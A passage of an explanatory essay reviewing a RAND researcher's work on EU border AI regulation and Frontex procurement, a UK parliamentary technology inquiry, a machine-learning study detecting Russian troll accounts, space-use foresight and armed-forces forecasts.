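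To support innovation, the Act requires every member state to set up at least one "sandbox", a supervised setting in which companies can develop and test AI. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. Statewatch's complaint is nearly the opposite, but both could be right. The Act can burden a company that sells recruitment software and still be lenient towards a border agency, because many of its exemptions are for police and migration authorities.

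### The dates in force in December 2026

The EU amended the Act in 2026 through a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a law firm's briefing, describes later deadlines for high-risk systems along with some new bans. The main dates are now these:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
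| 2 February 2025 | The first bans start to apply |
| 27 July 2026 | The amendment enters into force |
| 2 December 2026 | Two new bans start to apply |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties start for standalone high-risk systems, including the listed border uses |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties start for high-risk systems built into products |

The duties for border systems were originally due to begin in August 2026. The delay was partly meant to give companies the technical standards and guidelines they need before the duties begin, according to the Danish Standards announcement *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. Raposo thinks the EU only gained time and that the changes are more cosmetic than real. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, shows the law taking full effect in 2028.

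More than five years after Slapakova's commentary, the part of the law closest to her call for risk assessments does not yet bind border agencies. Some systems may have even longer to comply, because the 2024 text gave large EU databases that start operating before August 2027 until the end of 2030. These databases include the Entry/Exit System, which registers travellers' biometric data at the border, and ETIAS, a travel authorisation scheme that will use algorithms to profile applicants for security, migration and health risks.

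### What Frontex has done since

According to Jones and Lanneau, Frontex awarded a €2.6 million contract at the end of 2020 to Windward, a company founded by two former Israeli naval officers that sells software for predicting risks at sea. The EU had not yet adopted its AI law. RAND had delivered the study's final report that September, and maritime domain awareness was one of the nine areas it covered. The study may not have led to the contract, since Frontex could well have been planning the purchase already. But the deal does illustrate the team's point about dependence on suppliers from outside the EU.

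In January 2025, Frontex invited companies to show it AI-enabled border technology at an event the following month (Bielby, 2025, *Frontex seeks AI-enabled border security technologies for Industry Day*). It has also paid for field trials, including a drone surveillance network piloted under contract in Bulgaria, according to an investigation by four news organisations carried by the Pulitzer Center. Officials discussed the network at a closed-door meeting in Warsaw in September 2025. The journalists found that new border technology in Europe often gets little scrutiny, and that officials sometimes prefer the term "algorithms" to "AI".

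Frontex (2026) set out its research plans on 30 April in a statement tied to the 2028–2034 round of Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. It wants AI that processes large amounts of data for early warning and "predictive risk analysis", autonomous systems for air, sea and land, and contactless biometric checks for travellers. It aims to move from reacting to events to a "predict and prevent" posture. Biometric Update's *Frontex sets biometrics, AI research agenda for Horizon Europe 2028-2034* adds that the Commission has proposed doubling the whole programme's budget to €175 billion, of which border research would be only a part.

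The study already covered passport gates, drones and data analysis, so the technical agenda has changed less than one might expect. The emphasis on prediction is now stronger, and the AI Act may not cover all predictive systems. The Act lists systems that score an individual traveller as a migration risk as high-risk. A forecast that many people will reach a stretch of coast next week may fall outside that list because it assesses no particular person, even if patrols then use it to keep those people out.

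Frontex now calls itself a "knowledge broker" and wants to narrow the gap between research and "operational reality", which is close to what Slapakova recommended in 2021. She also suggested that Frontex direct research towards AI centred on human rights, but none of the five research areas in the 2026 statement is about that.

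## Foresight work on UK foreign policy, information, space and the armed forces

Slapakova's publications for 2021 also include written evidence to the Foreign Affairs Committee, the cross-party group of MPs that scrutinises Britain's Foreign Office. RAND Europe submitted the evidence (TFP0036) to an inquiry called "Tech and the future of UK foreign policy". Frontex and the Royal Australian Navy each paid RAND to answer a question they had set, whereas parliamentary committees invite evidence from anyone who wants to offer it and don't pay for it.

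According to Computer Weekly, the MPs asked which technologies were shifting power, how the Foreign Office could get private companies to use data and new technology responsibly, and whether digital currencies would change the balance of power. The inquiry began from a worry that British norms, which had shaped the old rules of trade and diplomacy, might not shape the new ones.

### What the MPs wanted and what they got

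*Encoding values* (2022), the Foreign Affairs Committee's report from the inquiry, described technology companies as new centres of power. Amazon provides much of the government's critical cloud infrastructure, and the algorithms of Google and Meta determine what people around the world see about foreign affairs.

The MPs also thought that Russia and China were using technical standards to rewrite international rules. For example, if an international body adopts a format for face-recognition data that includes a field for ethnicity, manufacturers will build cameras to fit the format, and every country that buys the cameras will get a tool for sorting people by ethnicity, even if it did not ask for one.

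The Committee called the government's response "incoherent and muted". It wanted one minister to have clear responsibility and Britain to work with other states on standards that protect rights. It warned that the US and the EU were discussing technology without Britain, which risked becoming "a rule-taker rather than a rule-maker". It also urged talks with "digital deciders" such as India and Brazil, which might otherwise drift towards authoritarian models. The MPs complained that the government supported start-ups but rarely stepped in when foreign buyers moved strategically important companies abroad.

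The government replied that October. The Foreign Affairs Committee (2022) highlighted three measures from the reply, all of which the Foreign Office could take by itself: a Technology Centre of Expertise, a larger network of technology envoys, and an exchange programme that places officials in technology companies. The exchange programme closely matches a recommendation that diplomats talk to the people who build products as well as to companies' policy teams. Alicia Kearns, by then the Committee's chair, welcomed the steps but said they would have to be judged by their results.

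The UK government published a fuller strategy, the *UK International Technology Strategy*, in 2023. In its foreword, the Foreign Secretary, James Cleverly, promised to work with allies so that the "free world" shapes global technology standards, which is close to what the Committee had asked for. But the partners he names there are the United States, Japan and Australia, which mostly agree with Britain already. The Committee's harder cases were India and Brazil, and countries like them are more likely to decide a contest over standards.

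None of this can be credited to RAND Europe's evidence. Judging by the number on the submission, the MPs received at least 35 others. They also questioned witnesses in person, and before any evidence arrived they were already worried about who writes the rules.

### Finding Russian trolls by how they write

Slapakova had already worked on a narrower part of the same problem. *Human–machine detection of online-based malign information* (Marcellino, Cox and colleagues, 2020) describes a program designed to tell Russian trolls from real American voters on Twitter. The trolls were accounts that posed as ordinary Americans to stir up division. The UK Ministry of Defence's science laboratory commissioned the study as a proof of concept. Slapakova is the fourth of six authors, and she discusses the study with the lead author, William Marcellino, on RAND's podcast *Expert Insights*.

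The study tests a tool on past data, so it isn't foresight. Unlike the Frontex workshop, it included a test with right and wrong answers.

The team started from a public list of accounts run by the Internet Research Agency, a Russian "troll factory", around the 2016 US presidential election. The full set contained nearly three million tweets from 2,848 accounts. Researchers at Clemson University had sorted the accounts by type, and the RAND team used 775 that posed as left-wing or right-wing Americans.

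To find the accounts the trolls had targeted, it then extracted the trolls' key terms and used them to collect English-language tweets from 2015 to 2017, which yielded about 1.9 million other accounts. An algorithm grouped these accounts by how often they interacted. There were two large camps, one backing Hillary Clinton and the other Donald Trump, each made up of smaller communities. One community on Clinton's side discussed Black Lives Matter and police brutality, and one on Trump's side discussed immigration and Islam in hostile terms.

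The team then trained a model to sort accounts into four categories: left-wing trolls, right-wing trolls, real liberals and real conservatives. Most such models are based on which words people use, but this one was based on "stance", measured with a Carnegie Mellon University dictionary that groups expressions by their role in an argument. "Illegal immigration" and "murder", for example, both count as "Public Vices", meaning unwelcome things in public life. Such a model could in principle work on topics that were not in its training data. The team used a random forest, a fairly simple algorithm that combines the predictions of many decision trees. A neural network might have performed better, but the researchers wanted to see which features distinguished the trolls.

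On average, the model put 71 per cent of accounts in the right category, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. It was right 87 per cent of the time when it only had to tell trolls from real supporters. Many of its mistakes were therefore probably about an account's politics rather than its authenticity, which makes sense for a method that largely ignores the topic.

The model was also slightly more accurate on the right, correctly sorting 74 per cent of right-wing trolls and real conservatives, compared with 69 per cent of left-wing trolls and 70 per cent of real liberals. Marcellino and colleagues attribute this to Clinton's supporters writing rather alike, which made them easier for Russians to imitate, while Trump's supporters varied much more.

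### Why 87 per cent is not enough

Trolls are very rare, so a model with 87 per cent accuracy could still flag mostly real people. If the model were run over every account in the study and made mistakes at the same rate, 13 per cent, with trolls and with real people, it would catch about 674 of the 775 trolls. It would also flag about 247,000 of the 1.9 million real people, so only about one flagged account in 370 would be a troll.

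The false alarms probably wouldn't be random either. The team found that the trolls copied the most divisive parts of each side's language: on the left, that the United States is fundamentally oppressive, and on the right, that it is under attack from outside. Many Americans sincerely believe one or the other and say so angrily, and such a model would most easily mistake them for Russian trolls. These mistakes could have a large effect on freedom of expression. *Towards an AI-based counter-disinformation framework*, a Leiden University blog post that draws on the study, suggests that designers of such tools consider that effect.

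Marcellino and colleagues want the British government to map the groups that hostile states are trying to influence and to show those groups how trolls play on their grievances. Officials can do both without accusing individual accounts of being trolls. The researchers also write that their analysis "opens the door" to identifying trolls in real time, where the false alarms would do harm.

RAND's *A Machine Learning Approach Could Help Counter Disinformation* (2020), a commentary from the same month, discusses the model alongside other measures, such as media-literacy courses and WhatsApp's new limits on forwarding messages. The forwarding limit is cruder than the model, but it slows false rumours without anyone having to identify who is lying.

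The data also has problems. The team treated the 1.9 million accounts as authentic, so any troll that American investigators had missed would have been counted as a real voter. The researchers acknowledge that "we cannot speak to how valid this stance technology is", only that the stance dictionary worked. They quote no tweets because RAND's ethics committee had asked them to protect the people in the data. This was the right decision, but it means readers can't see what a misjudged supporter wrote.

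The team also assumed that what it learned from one American election would carry over to other arguments between left and right, including Brexit. It collected tweets from the first three months of 2019 and found three communities: Brexiteers, Remainers, and an international group that favoured Remain. It left testing the model on these communities to a later project. A proper test would need a list of confirmed trolls like the one that made the American data so useful.

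In 2026, anyone can use a language model to write posts in almost any style, so a detector trained on the posts of one Russian office in 2016 would at least need retraining.

### From false information to culture

In 2024, Slapakova returned to the information environment to study how emerging technologies could shape culture. RAND lists two publications on the subject from that year, the main one by Thue, Slapakova, Hughes, Fraser and Aquilino. The subject is broader than trolling, because a technology can change how people understand events even when nobody is lying to them.

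Personal AI assistants illustrate this, though the example is not the team's. If most people get their news from an assistant that tailors every summary, two neighbours may no longer hear the same account of a prime minister's speech. They may come to trust the assistant more than any newspaper or official, and have fewer shared facts to argue about. A government that once reached everyone through one broadcast would then also have to reach people through their assistants. It might, for example, get the companies that run them to agree to pass on flood warnings word for word. The government would also become more dependent on those companies, which was the Foreign Affairs Committee's concern.

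### Two hundred uses for space

*Future uses of space out to 2050* summarises a 2022 study that the UK Space Agency asked RAND to carry out to support Britain's National Space Strategy. Researchers from RAND Europe's futures centre and the RAND Space Enterprise Initiative examined how people might use space by 2050, who the main players would be, and how well placed Britain was.

They identified around 200 possible uses and sorted them into 15 clusters. Some are obvious, such as telecommunications, defence and scientific research. Others include agriculture, finance, medicine, tourism and "illicit activities". Including crime was sensible because governments also need to prepare for the uses they will have to police.

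The upstream part of the space industry gets spacecraft into space, for example by launching rockets, and the downstream part sells services that use them, such as an app that uses satellite images to show farmers when to water their fields. The researchers expected change in both, and thought that by 2050 the space sector might be nearly inseparable from the rest of the economy. GPS is already like this, since most people who use it to find a restaurant don't think of themselves as customers of the space industry.

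If the researchers are right, a space agency will control a shrinking share of the important decisions about space, because farming, transport and health regulators will make many of them without thinking of them as space decisions. The researchers advised Britain to take account of this convergence, but it also makes it harder to say who in government should act on the rest of their advice.

They expected new technology, falling launch costs and commercialisation to help the space economy grow, and regulation and social attitudes to hold it back. They did not expect technology alone to settle the outcome, a view also found in the STOA study of the 2040 battlefield. Their other advice was to work with allies, keep encouraging innovation, and clarify what Britain offers as a partner. Few would dispute the first two recommendations, but the third is more useful because a medium-sized country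 can't pursue 200 uses of space and has to know what it is unusually good at.

Slapakova discussed the study with her colleague James Black in RAND's *Expert Insights* (2022), with examples from fields including defence, manufacturing, climate protection and tourism.

### Forecasts and scenarios for the armed forces community

All five 2026 publications that RAND lists for Slapakova look ahead in some way. They are the mental health scenarios, the veterans forecast, the Royal Navy study, an estimate of the current and future number of bereaved people in the armed forces community, and a forecast of the size and make-up of the whole community.

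The number of veterans can be forecast more reliably than some of these other subjects. Someone who leaves the Army at 40 in 2026 will be 59 in 2045 if still alive, and death rates usually change slowly. Galley and Slapakova's assumption that historical trends persist is therefore reasonable for this forecast, although a large war or the return of conscription would invalidate it.

Mental health is much harder to project because it depends on what people experience in future wars, how willing they are to ask for help, and what help is available. A charity could use a forecast of veterans' ages to decide roughly how many care-home places to fund, but it can use mental health scenarios only to check whether its counselling service would cope in each one and to decide how much spare capacity it can afford.
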